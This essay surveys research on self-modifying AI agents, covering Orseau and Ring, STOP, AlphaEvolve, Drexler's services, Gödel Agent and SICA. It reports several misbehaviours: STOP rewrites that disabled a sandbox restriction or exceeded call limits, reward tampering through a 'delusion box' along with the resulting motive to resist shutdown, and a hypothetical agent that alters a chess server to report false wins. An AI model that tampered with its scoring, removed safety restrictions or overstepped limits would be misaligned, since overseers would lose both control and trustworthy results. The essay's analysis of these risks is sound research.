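*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) had already studied a value function equivalent to the realistic one. Orseau and Ring based their agent on AIXI, a theoretical planner that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and searches exhaustively for the best action. At each step their agent outputs an action and the code that will run next. An ordinary planner's equations assume that the same agent will make all later decisions. Orseau and Ring replace that assumption with a call to the chosen code, which they describe as the policy of "the next agent". With unlimited computing power, their agent may never need to rewrite itself, because it can simulate any better program and copy its actions.

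They then let the environment read the agent's code, so that it can reward the agent for being a particular program. In the Simpleton Gambit, a trusted scientist offers eternal happiness to anyone who agrees to become as intelligent as a stone. To accept, the agent must become a program that takes the same action forever.

Let p be the probability that the offer is genuine, and let r be the average reward per step if the agent refuses a genuine offer. Accepting is worth at least p per step, even if a false offer leaves the agent with nothing. Refusing is worth at most (1 − p) + pr, even if the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 per step whenever the offer is false. Accepting is certainly better if p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, a reward-maximising agent accepts if it is more than two-thirds sure that the offer is genuine.

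This agent correctly predicts that the simpleton it would become will do the same thing forever. It accepts the change because its goal is reward, not intelligence. An agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself will protect its goals, but it will protect its abilities only where its goals depend on them.

Orseau and Ring also describe a survival agent, which refuses the deal in every environment. Its utility is 1 as long as its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. The utility function only has to compare two strings, even though the goal sounds like a wish to go on being oneself.

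### Small errors that grow

A real planner makes mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices are slightly worse than optimal. At the start, such an agent's expected discounted utility is within a small amount ε of the best possible. They prove that after t steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

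```
min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1 / (1−γ) )
```

The first term follows from discounting. A loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ at step 1, so the initial guarantee allows larger losses at later steps. The second term is the most any agent can lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at first, about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. An agent that keeps a fixed policy within ε of the best in every situation never faces a loss of more than ε.

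Mistaken goals and beliefs do not compound in this way. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is off by at most 0.005 at each step, it loses at most 0.1 with the same discount factor, whether at step 1 or step 45. It still makes the best choices according to its slightly mistaken utility function, so it never installs a policy that scores worse on that function. Tětek and colleagues prove that the loss from wrong beliefs about the environment has a similar limit that does not grow over time.

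That limit is less reassuring for self-prediction than it seems, because it applies to beliefs about the percepts the environment will return, and the model assumes that the agent knows which policy it is installing. An agent that misjudged what its successor would do could choose a bad one, and that seems closer to the kind of error that compounds. However, the theorem gives a worst case, and many slightly imperfect agents would do much better.

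Tětek and colleagues think that knowing it is imperfect would not necessarily help the agent, at least in their model, because its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether a different model of limited rationality would make an agent more reluctant to modify itself.

### Learning to predict oneself

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what each edit would do to it, and they name learning this as the next step. Since then, researchers have mostly changed the theorems' assumptions instead of disputing the proofs. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with predictions of the agent's own behaviour. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers an agent that is part of its environment and predicts its own actions along with everything else. It chooses as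 an optimal planner would if it can trust its future self to choose well, which is doubtful if an earlier edit may have damaged the agent.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) comes closest to asserting that stable self-modification requires self-knowledge. It sketches a proof that a system with rich resources that uses a particular method to keep its goals stable must maintain a fairly high degree of self-understanding. Even if the full proof works, it covers only systems that use this method, and the understanding could be an accurate third-person description.

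### Running the candidate instead of predicting it

In the chess example, an outer loop could avoid prediction by playing 100 games with each version and counting the wins. It would find about 80 wins for the original, 90 for the patched version and 10 for the third, and install the patch. Chance could change the ranking, but with these win rates the patched version would win more games than the original about 97% of the time.

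The trial ranks candidates as the realistic value function would, because both use the original standard to score what the new policy does. Each candidate chooses its own moves, and the outer loop counts wins in the same way for every candidate. The ranking would be the same even if the program that proposed the patch were ignorant or hedonistic.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that might modify itself must be able to predict the consequences. The chess trial suggests a narrower conclusion, that whatever makes the edit must predict its effects if it has to commit before seeing them. Prediction also has its own difficulties, such as the Löbian obstacle for agents that rely on proof.

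Testing works only if something can restore the old program afterward. An agent that accepts the Simpleton Gambit becomes a simpleton that cannot undo the choice, so if the offer was false, it is trapped permanently. A coding agent can safely test a new prompt on a copy of itself, but it cannot safely test deleting the only backup. An outer loop that the agent cannot edit removes much of this danger, but if the agent can edit that loop too, a bad change may disable the mechanism that would have reversed it.

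A trial can also end too early. In Tětek and colleagues' setting, with the numbers above, a policy could act perfectly for 44 steps, earn nothing from step 45 onward and still count as within 0.1 of the best. It would get a perfect score on a 40-step test. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a subtler delayed effect, which Wang and colleagues identified in 2025. An edit can improve an agent's performance now while making it worse at learning from later corrections. According to that analysis, general guarantees about learning remain valid only if the models the agent can reach by editing itself have a fixed limit on their capacity. Otherwise, the agent could become flexible enough to fit any finite set of corrections without learning the pattern behind them. A test of present skill would not reveal this. A forecast might, but only if it covered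 the agent's future learning, which is hard to predict.

The remaining weakness is in the tests. Suppose the chess program had a fourth option, to alter the chess server so that it reports every game as a win. An outer loop that reads its results from that server would count 100 wins out of 100. The realistic agent would do no better, because its utility function scores reported wins. It would rate this option at 10 and prefer it to the patch. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts the function takes as input.

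Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that have a "delusion box", a device that lets them rewrite their own inputs. A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show a constant reward of 1. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids using it constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from invented inputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering with the reward is the optimal policy for any agent that strictly maximises reward, and that this tampering gives the agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

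Foresight can make tampering more likely. An accurate planner would work out that altering the server raises its score, while a system that tries random edits would discover this only by chance. Keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach protects against tampering by either, and doesn't require the agent to represent itself.

### The program that will run next

Where foresight is necessary, the agent has to predict its later policy, but it is less clear that it has to regard that policy as its own. Suppose another team's program will replace the chess program for the ten games, and the chess program can choose a successor that wins 80%, 90% or 10% of its games. If its utility function still counts wins in those games, the realistic value function rates the three choices 8, 9 and 1, as before. The calculation uses only the successor's policy and the present utility function, so the result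 is the same whether or not the successor is the same agent.

The ignorant agent arguably identifies too closely with its later self, because it assumes that whatever acts tomorrow will choose as it would today. The realistic agent avoids this mistake by treating its later self much like a stranger's program, which might behave differently.

A planning agent that can alter its own future choices needs to know which program will run next. Everitt and colleagues build this knowledge into their model by defining the second part of each action as the next policy. A coding agent has to discover it. Like Lewis's two gods, the agent could have a complete description of every folder on a server without knowing which one supplies its own prompts. Before deleting a folder as the first step of a plan, it needs to know whether the process that will carry out the second step depends on that folder. The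 belief "this is my folder" would be enough. So would "the process assigned to this task runs from folder 3", provided the agent recognizes "this task" as the one it is planning. The designers could make that connection in the scaffold, as Schmidhuber did with `check()`, or leave the agent to infer it.

The agent itself may not need to do the forecasting. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, consider an agent whose environment stores and computes it, like a pattern in a simulated world. They define the best initial program as the one whose whole sequence of later states has the highest expected value. The programmers use this standard to choose the program, which need not represent the utility function. In this model, whatever selects the initial program makes the genuine choice, and Orseau and Ring leave "Who is the agent?" as an open question.

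## Improvers that treat themselves as one more program: the Self-Taught Optimizer and AlphaEvolve

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, rewrites its own code by trying several versions and keeping the one that scores best. It doesn't prove anything about the new version or predict what it will do. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) describes a short Python program that uses a language model to improve whatever code it receives, and reports the results of running the program on its own code.

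### The slot that the improver's own code fills

The program is an improver, and it takes three inputs: a utility u, a solution s and a language model L. The solution is a string, normally the source code of some program. The utility combines a function that scores solutions with a text description of that function for the model to read. The improver returns a new solution:

```
s' = I(u, s, L)
```

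It has succeeded if u(s′) is well above u(s). Leaving out details such as spending limits, the starting version, or seed improver, amounts to this:

```
def improve(u, s, L):
    prompt = "Improve the following solution: " + s
    prompt += " You will be evaluated based on this score function: " + u.text
    candidates = L.generate(prompt)
    return max(candidates, key=u)
```

The last line scores every candidate and returns the best.

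To score an improver, Zelikman and colleagues run it on a set D of ordinary problems, which they call downstream tasks, and average the scores of the solutions it returns. This average is the meta-utility:

```
û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u( I(u, s, L) )      summed over the tasks (u, s) in D
```

Suppose D contains five prediction tasks, and an improver returns programs that are 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50% accurate. Its meta-utility is 60%.

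The meta-utility takes a string of code and returns a number, like any other utility. An improver can therefore work on improvers, and STOP's update rule makes each one work on itself:

```
I_t = I_{t-1}( û, I_{t-1}, L )
```

In the first round, a loop calls the seed improver with the meta-utility as u and the seed improver's own source code as s. The improver puts that code and a description of the meta-utility into a prompt, and GPT-4 returns several rewritten improvers. The meta-utility scores each one by running it on the downstream tasks, where it prompts GPT-4 and selects solutions. The seed improver then returns the rewrite with the highest average score. In round 2, the loop calls that rewrite with its own code as the program to improve.

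An ordinary task and a round of self-improvement differ only in what goes into the slots:

```
improve(accuracy,     solver_code,   GPT4)    # an ordinary task
improve(meta_utility, improver_code, GPT4)    # a round of self-improvement
```

`improve` never checks whether s is its own source code. The seed prompt contains the role "expert computer science researcher and programmer" and a request for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial", but no mention of self-improvement. The description of the meta-utility does reveal that the solution is an improver, so the system includes a description of itself, but in the third person. One version of this description is a short program with a comment saying that the program tests how well the algorithm in one string improves the algorithm in another.

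STOP gives its improver more control than `improve.py` had, because the improver scores the candidates and picks the winner in its last line. An edit to the improver can therefore change how it selects later edits. The outer loop calls the latest improver a set number of times and never checks whether it is better than the previous one. The seed improver compares the new candidates only with one another, so a round can produce a worse improver. The Gödel machine also allows rewrites of the part that judges rewrites, but only after a proof.

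The meta-utility rewards an improver for solving downstream tasks, but the next round of STOP needs one that is good at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the first skill as a stand-in for the second, partly because the obvious definition of the second is circular. In an appendix, they offer a definition that works for programs that don't need a starting solution. It scores a program by flipping a coin. On heads, the score is the program's performance on the downstream tasks. On tails, the program must write a replacement, and its score is whatever the replacement earns under the same rule, starting with a new flip. With a fair coin, the process uses two programs on average before it reaches a downstream task. The rule is well defined even though it refers to itself, for the same reason that a recursive function is. An objective can therefore reward self-improvement explicitly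 without requiring the program to represent itself.

### GPT-4 and two weaker models

The main experiment used a task called learning parity with noise. Each problem has a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new ones.

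Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the resulting improvers on 50 new instances. The mean test score started at about 61% for the seed improver and rose over rounds 1 to 3, although some runs did not improve in every round. For comparison, asking GPT-4 for a single improvement scored 57.7%, not counting attempts that crashed. A greedy method that kept improving the best solution until its budget ran out scored 64.2%.

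Neither baseline keeps the modifier fixed, which would have meant computing I₀(û, I_{t−1}, L) in every round. A fixed-modifier comparison could show a benefit from self-editing only from round 2 onward, because the seed improver does the editing in round 1 either way.

They also took one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds on the parity task, and applied it to five new tasks without further changes:

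| Task | Starting solution | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a competition puzzle) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities), modified | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying a set of logical clauses) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

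The improved version did better on every task, although the gain on quadratic assignment was small. One reason it could transfer is that GPT-4 never saw the parity task while rewriting the improver. The prompt contained only the improver's code and a general description of the meta-utility, so it had to propose general strategies.

Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an improver's average score on sample tasks can differ from its expected score on new tasks of the same kind. The bound is too loose to explain these results. For a 1,000-character improver written in a 100-character alphabet, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 460,000 independent sample tasks. STOP used five copies of one task, so the evidence for transfer comes from the results in the table.

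Part of the improved improver's gain may come from making more attempts. The seed improver requests one batch of candidates, while its successor requests three, each at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The successor also stores scores so that it doesn't test the same candidate twice. One line, under a comment about adjusting the temperatures dynamically, calculates new values that never reach the model. The comment is a mistaken self-description, but the line remained because the test scored the program as a whole.

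With GPT-3.5, the mean score fell, and only three of 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Some of its ideas did little harm to task solutions but damaged the improver. One idea, replacing strings at random in a small share of lines, is more likely to break a long program than a short one. Mixtral, an open-weight model, also made the improver worse on average, but more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless changes to prompts or documentation.

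All three models used the same procedure, and no label identified the code as their own. The simplest explanation for the difference is that GPT-4 was better at programming. It may also have been better at recognising that the code had produced its prompt, but these experiments did not measure that.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how much a system like STOP can improve while its model stays frozen. If a quality score starts at 0.6 and can't exceed 1, all later gains total at most 0.4, so they must eventually shrink toward zero. They assume that the model sets the final limit, but suggest that a rewritten scaffold could make new edits possible before the system reaches it. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds, so it can make changes it previously couldn't check. The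 agent needs to know that the script exists, but not that it wrote the script. They propose an experiment that would add scaffold features one at a time to a fixed model, but do not run it. In STOP, GPT-4's later edits tended to be smaller refinements of an existing strategy, which fits diminishing returns.

### A broken score and a dropped restriction

STOP also produced two kinds of behaviour that would look like scheming in a person. One came from an error in the scoring code, which added up the correct predictions and divided by the number of test strings. Some rewritten programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000% instead of failing.

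This can easily happen by accident. If 20 predictions are in a column and the 20 correct labels are in a row, Python's NumPy library compares every prediction with every label. That makes 400 comparisons, and about half of them match by chance. Dividing those roughly 200 matches by 20 gives a score of 10, or 1000%. A program can get this score just by formatting its answer badly, without any representation of itself or of the test, and an improver that picks the highest score will then choose that program.

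The other case involved a safety restriction. Zelikman and colleagues added a setting to the seed improver that was meant to limit what code could do during testing. They asked GPT-4 for 10,000 independent rewrites and searched the text for signs that the restriction was gone. They found such signs in 42 rewrites (0.42%), compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. When they added a warning not to change the setting, the rates were slightly higher, at 0.46% and 0.17%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers did not run any of this code.

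Where GPT-4's plans mentioned removing the restriction, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. A programmer tidying somebody else's code might delete a slow safety check for the same reason, so the edit doesn't require self-identification. The stated reason isn't conclusive, because a model's comments may leave out some of what influenced an edit. A better test would be to put the same restriction in an unrelated program and see whether GPT-4 removes it as often.

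Selection can also favour rule-breaking that no model planned. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, most programs initially stayed within them. The few that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them.

### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

In STOP, the improver improves its own code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly works on other programs, but some of them help train and run the language models it depends on.

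A user of AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) provides a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step it selects one program to modify and some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt to one of Google's Gemini models. It applies the changes the model suggests, runs the evaluation function and adds the new program to the database. The database preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

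An example prompt includes the instruction "Act as an expert software developer" and introduces "the current program we are trying to improve". The same wording would work for a scheduling rule or a piece of Gemini's own training code.

AlphaEvolve does edit one part of its own scaffold, the instructions in its prompts. The model can suggest new instructions, and these evolve in a second database much as the programs do in the first. When Novikov and colleagues switched this off, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding fast methods for multiplying matrices.

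Its work on Google's infrastructure included the following:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | How people or tests checked it |
|---|---|---|
| How a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini divides its work | Routine 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter | Timing on real chips, including input sizes kept out of the search |
| Attention code for running a transformer, the type of network behind most language models | 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then expert confirmation for all inputs |
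| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Validation by TPU designers |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Simulation on recent workloads, then measurements after deployment |

The two figures for training are compatible because the routine is only a small part of training. Making it 23% faster removes about 19% of its running time, so a 1% saving overall implies that the routine took up roughly 5% of total training time. The circuit change was less of an advance than it sounds, because standard design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

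Google DeepMind reported in its 2025 public announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, that the system had made the training of its own underlying models more efficient. This depended on Google's engineers, who chose a training routine to optimize, collected realistic inputs for it and defined success as a shorter running time. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the routine's work, and Google put it into production. AlphaEvolve could benefit once Google trained a new Gemini model and used it in the system. The engineers knew that the routine helped train the models behind AlphaEvolve, but the search needed only the code and its running time.

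A shorter training run leads to a model that is better at editing code only if Google spends the savings on something useful, such as more training. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes "on the order of months". If each cycle cut training time by 1% and there were two cycles a year, training would take about 10% less time after five years. Novikov and colleagues also suggest improving the next models more directly, by training them to reproduce the results that current models reach only with AlphaEvolve's help.

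A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it also found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data, a task that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit that went into the next chips, and described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The process involves a language model running on one chip, a file describing another and a company that manufactures the result, but the metaphor gives the chips a single self with a brain and a body.

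Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

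Even with wider access, users still have to specify a goal. They must provide an initial program and usually a way to score its successors. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering constraints they had left unstated and working out which scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The same difficulty arises in defining what counts as an improvement for a self-improving system, and a more accurate self-model would not remove it.

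### Drexler's alternative to a self-improving agent

AlphaEvolve resembles a pattern that K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that AI could accelerate its own development without a single agent that repeatedly redesigns itself, although many accounts of rapid AI progress feature one.

The argument starts from the tasks of AI research, in which developers collect data, propose designs, write code, run experiments and compare results. Each task has a product, and developers can automate it separately. Drexler calls the resulting systems services. A service does a defined job with limited time and resources, then delivers its result. One service might propose network designs while another tests them, and developers can use better designs to build better services. If services cover enough of the work,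 including developing new services, progress can become recursive.

In this picture, the technology improves as a whole. A service that writes faster code may help produce its own replacement without needing a goal of becoming better or a plan for what to do afterward. STOP's improver fits this description quite well. It takes a utility, a solution and a model, returns a string and stops. The outer loop then starts it again, and self-improvement happens over the sequence of calls.

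Drexler claimed that AI development doesn't need self-improving agents and that people can get the benefits of advanced AI by other means. He did not claim that such agents are impossible, or that nobody will build one. People could also inspect the work at the points where one service passes its results to another.

The main objection is that competition will favour unified agents. Dividing research into services adds work, because something has to decide which task comes next and pass information between tasks. If people do this, they may become the slowest part of the process. A company that lets one agent choose the experiments, run them and act on the results could then overtake a company that keeps the tasks separate. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued similarly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to choose their own actions will be more capable and more valuable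 than those that only advise people. He reasoned partly that an agent can also decide what to learn from and how to use its computing time.

I think this is a strong objection to Drexler's forecast, but a weaker one to the claim that recursive improvement doesn't require a unified agent, since a slower method can still work. It also doesn't show that the agent would need self-identification, since third-person information about bottlenecks and the cost of experiments could be enough to manage AI research.

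### How much of the labs' code AI writes

Work inside AI companies now has features of both pictures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which Anthropic thinks was also somewhat too high. The 80% figure covers the company's codebase in general, so it doesn't show how much of the code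 trains Claude or forms part of its scaffold.

Claude's strongest results come from work that resembles one of Drexler's services. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

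Anthropic has also tried handing more of the research process to a group of Claude agents. It gave them an open problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and let them devise their own experiments. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

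Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked several models to propose a next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the proposals. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude is improving at decisions that Drexler's services could leave to people. It does not show that Claude has better judgement overall, because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly.

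Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says that AI has not reached this point. A system could do this without regarding the successor as a continuation of itself.

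## Gödel Agent and SICA: agents described as editing themselves

STOP's improver received its own source code in a prompt that never identified the code as its own. Two later papers refer to an agent's self much more freely. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent with "self-awareness", whose prompt describes the language model as a self-evolving agent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which edits "its own codebase". These phrases refer to identifiable parts of each program, but "own code" means different things in the two systems.

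### Replacing a function in a running program

Gödel Agent edits its code in the computer's memory while that code is running. Suppose a Python program has loaded a module called `agent_module`, which contains a function called `solver`:

```
def solver(task):
    return ask_model(task)
```

While the program runs, it can define a second function and put it in the first one's place:

```
def vote(task):
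    answers = [ask_model(task) for _ in range(5)]
    return most_common(answers)

agent_module.solver = vote
```

The last line is a monkey patch, which changes a program's functions or classes while it runs. Python looks up `agent_module.solver` each time the program calls it, so every later call asks the model five times and returns the most common answer. The file on disk still contains the old version.

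A running function keeps its old code until it finishes. An agent's main function is usually a loop that runs until the work is done, so changes to it don't take effect while the agent is working. Gödel Agent's main function instead calls itself at the end of each round. The new call uses any replacement code, so the agent can rewrite its main function too.

In each round, a language model chooses from four basic actions. `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code from memory, and `interact` tests the current solver on a set of validation problems. `self_update` installs new code, and `continue_improve` starts the next round. Yin and colleagues summarise a round as

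```
π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t( π_t, I_t, r_t, g )
```

where π is the code that solves tasks, I is the code that makes improvements, r is the latest score and g is the goal. As in STOP, I is both the program doing the work and part of its own input.

The "self-awareness" is the `self_inspect` action. In a footnote, Yin and colleagues define it as the agent's ability to "introspect and read its own code and files", and say they don't mean awareness in any philosophical sense. In the terms used for `improve.py`, this is self-application plus a self-description. The description also leaves out the model. GPT-4o chose the edits in their experiments, but it ran on OpenAI's servers, and the Python program contained only the code that called it. The agent therefore couldn't learn anything about GPT-4o's weights by inspecting its own memory.

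### What running memory adds to a file

After a monkey patch, an agent's source file is out of date, so the agent has to read its current code from memory. Memory also holds values that may not be on disk, such as the latest score or the error that stopped the previous action.

Reading a file by its path returns whatever is stored there, which could be an old copy or another agent's code, whereas a program that inspects its own variables gets those of the process it is running in. If ten copies of Gödel Agent run side by side, each reads its own memory without needing any information about which of the ten it is. The Gödel machine's memory-reading instruction worked the same way.

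The model, though, receives ordinary text containing function names and values. An engineer could attach a debugger to the process, copy the same text and send it to a model with no connection to the agent. The operating system and Python guarantee that the text describes the process that requested it, but the model can use that fact only if it has information about where the text came from.

Editing a program in memory while it runs is also riskier than editing its files. An agent that edits files can start the new version as a second process and keep working in the old one. Gödel Agent can test a new solver before relying on it, but it finds out whether a new main function works by running it.

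### Scores and failures

Yin and colleagues started Gödel Agent with a simple solver that asks a model to reason step by step. They ran the agent six times on each of four benchmarks, with up to 30 rounds of improvement per run. GPT-4o made the edits, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions in the final tests. They mainly compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search, an earlier system in which a fixed program designs new agents.

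| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 28.0% | 53.4% | 64.2% | 90.6% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 65.4% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 87.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2% | 34.6% | 34.9% | 55.7% |

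Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search on only one of the four benchmarks, MGSM, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other three. A full set of 30 rounds on all four benchmarks cost about $15 with Gödel Agent, compared with $300 with Meta Agent Search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the editor change, because the two systems also differ in many other ways.

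The best program for MGSM is a short one that asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step solutions, tells it to verify each step and returns the most common answer. A standard method that also picks the most common of several answers scored only 28.2%, so the prompt's wording or the answer format probably explains much of the gain.

The unrestricted version did far better mainly because, on some tasks, the agent began sending questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. An engineer could have made a similar improvement by changing the name of the model. Similarly, in a case study on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the agent failed six times to improve a solver that relied on a language model. It then replaced the solver with a program that searches through the possible combinations, and accuracy rose to 100%. Because this edit removed the language model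 from the solver, it is hard to describe as a system preserving or developing itself.

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how often self-editing went wrong. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 trials, and in 14 the final agent was worse than the original. Four trials ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code that starts the next round. Recovery depended heavily on a routine that catches errors and passes the error message to the next round. Without it, the MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Removing the option to reason before acting lowered the score to 50.8%.

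The four crashes are a practical case of a danger Everitt and colleagues described, in which an edit changes the program that has to carry out the rest of the plan. To avoid them, GPT-4o would need the information that the next round depends on the function it is editing, and would then have to write a replacement that works. A comment in the code could supply that information. An outer loop that saved each working version and restarted the agent after a crash would protect the agent without the model having to predict the problem.

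### "You are a self-evolving agent"

Gödel Agent's goal prompt begins with "You are a self-evolving agent". It then gives the agent's name, class and module, and describes it as running in an active Python environment. The agent's "primary goal" is to keep improving "your ability to solve tasks".

Most of this opening identifies the code to edit. GPT-4o needs the object's name and module to write a patch that works. The prompt could give the same facts in the third person: "The program to improve is `self_evolving_agent`, an instance of the `Agent` class in `agent_module`. It is running now, and any edit you make takes effect in it immediately." The edits would still go to the same place, because `self_update` installs new code in the running process whether or not GPT-4o treats that code as part of itself.

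The original wording isn't entirely accurate, either. The prompt goes to GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 answers the questions in the final tests, so "your ability to solve tasks" refers to the ability of a program that can call a different model from the one addressed. The sentence makes sense if "you" means the whole program, including GPT-4o, but GPT-4o would have to infer that.

Yin and colleagues ask whether a language model can understand that it is part of the code being modified, and whether an agent could become aware of its own existence or would only improve its state "as an external observer". They leave both questions for future work.

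Changing "you" to "the agent" could still affect which edits GPT-4o proposes. The model might mostly edit the solver and leave the improvement code alone, or it might take more risks with code that the prompt no longer describes as its own. These are guesses, since Yin and colleagues tested removing tools from the agent but not changing this wording.

### SICA: the best agent so far edits the next

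SICA is a more conventional coding agent. It can open and overwrite files, run shell commands, and delegate parts of a task to sub-agents that specialise in coding, problem-solving or reasoning. Robeyns and colleagues point out that Gödel Agent has special tools for modifying small parts of itself, whereas SICA uses its general coding tools on its whole Python codebase.

SICA's outer loop tests each version of the agent on a set of benchmarks and stores the results. It then takes the best version so far, gives it access to the archive of earlier versions and their results, and asks it to find and implement an improvement to its own code. The edited code becomes the next version, and the loop repeats. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps an archive, but it sometimes builds on agents that are not the best so far.

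"Best" takes account of cost and speed as well as accuracy. For each problem, the utility is

```
U = 0.5 · score
  + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10))
  + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))
```

and the outer loop halves U if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves a problem in two minutes for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15, or 0.85. If it solves the problem but hits the time limit, at the same cost, it gets only 0.35. An agent that gives up at once and spends nothing gets 0.5. The formula could therefore reward an agent for abandoning difficult problems early, although the benchmark scores suggest that this was not the main thing SICA learned to do.

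SICA's first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow and used a lot of tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. Its first edit added a "Smart Editor" that chooses between ways of editing a file, and later versions could write just the lines that change. SICA also built a tool that summarises relevant code and, in its ninth edit, one that analyses a Python program's syntax to find where it defines a given name.

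Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. The main benchmark was 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues in Python projects that people filtered so that every task can be solved.

| Benchmark | Original agent | After 15 edits | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 problems | 17% | 51% | 53% |
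| LiveCodeBench, 50 problems (competitive programming) | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| File editing | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Finding definitions in a codebase | 35% | 40% | 43% |

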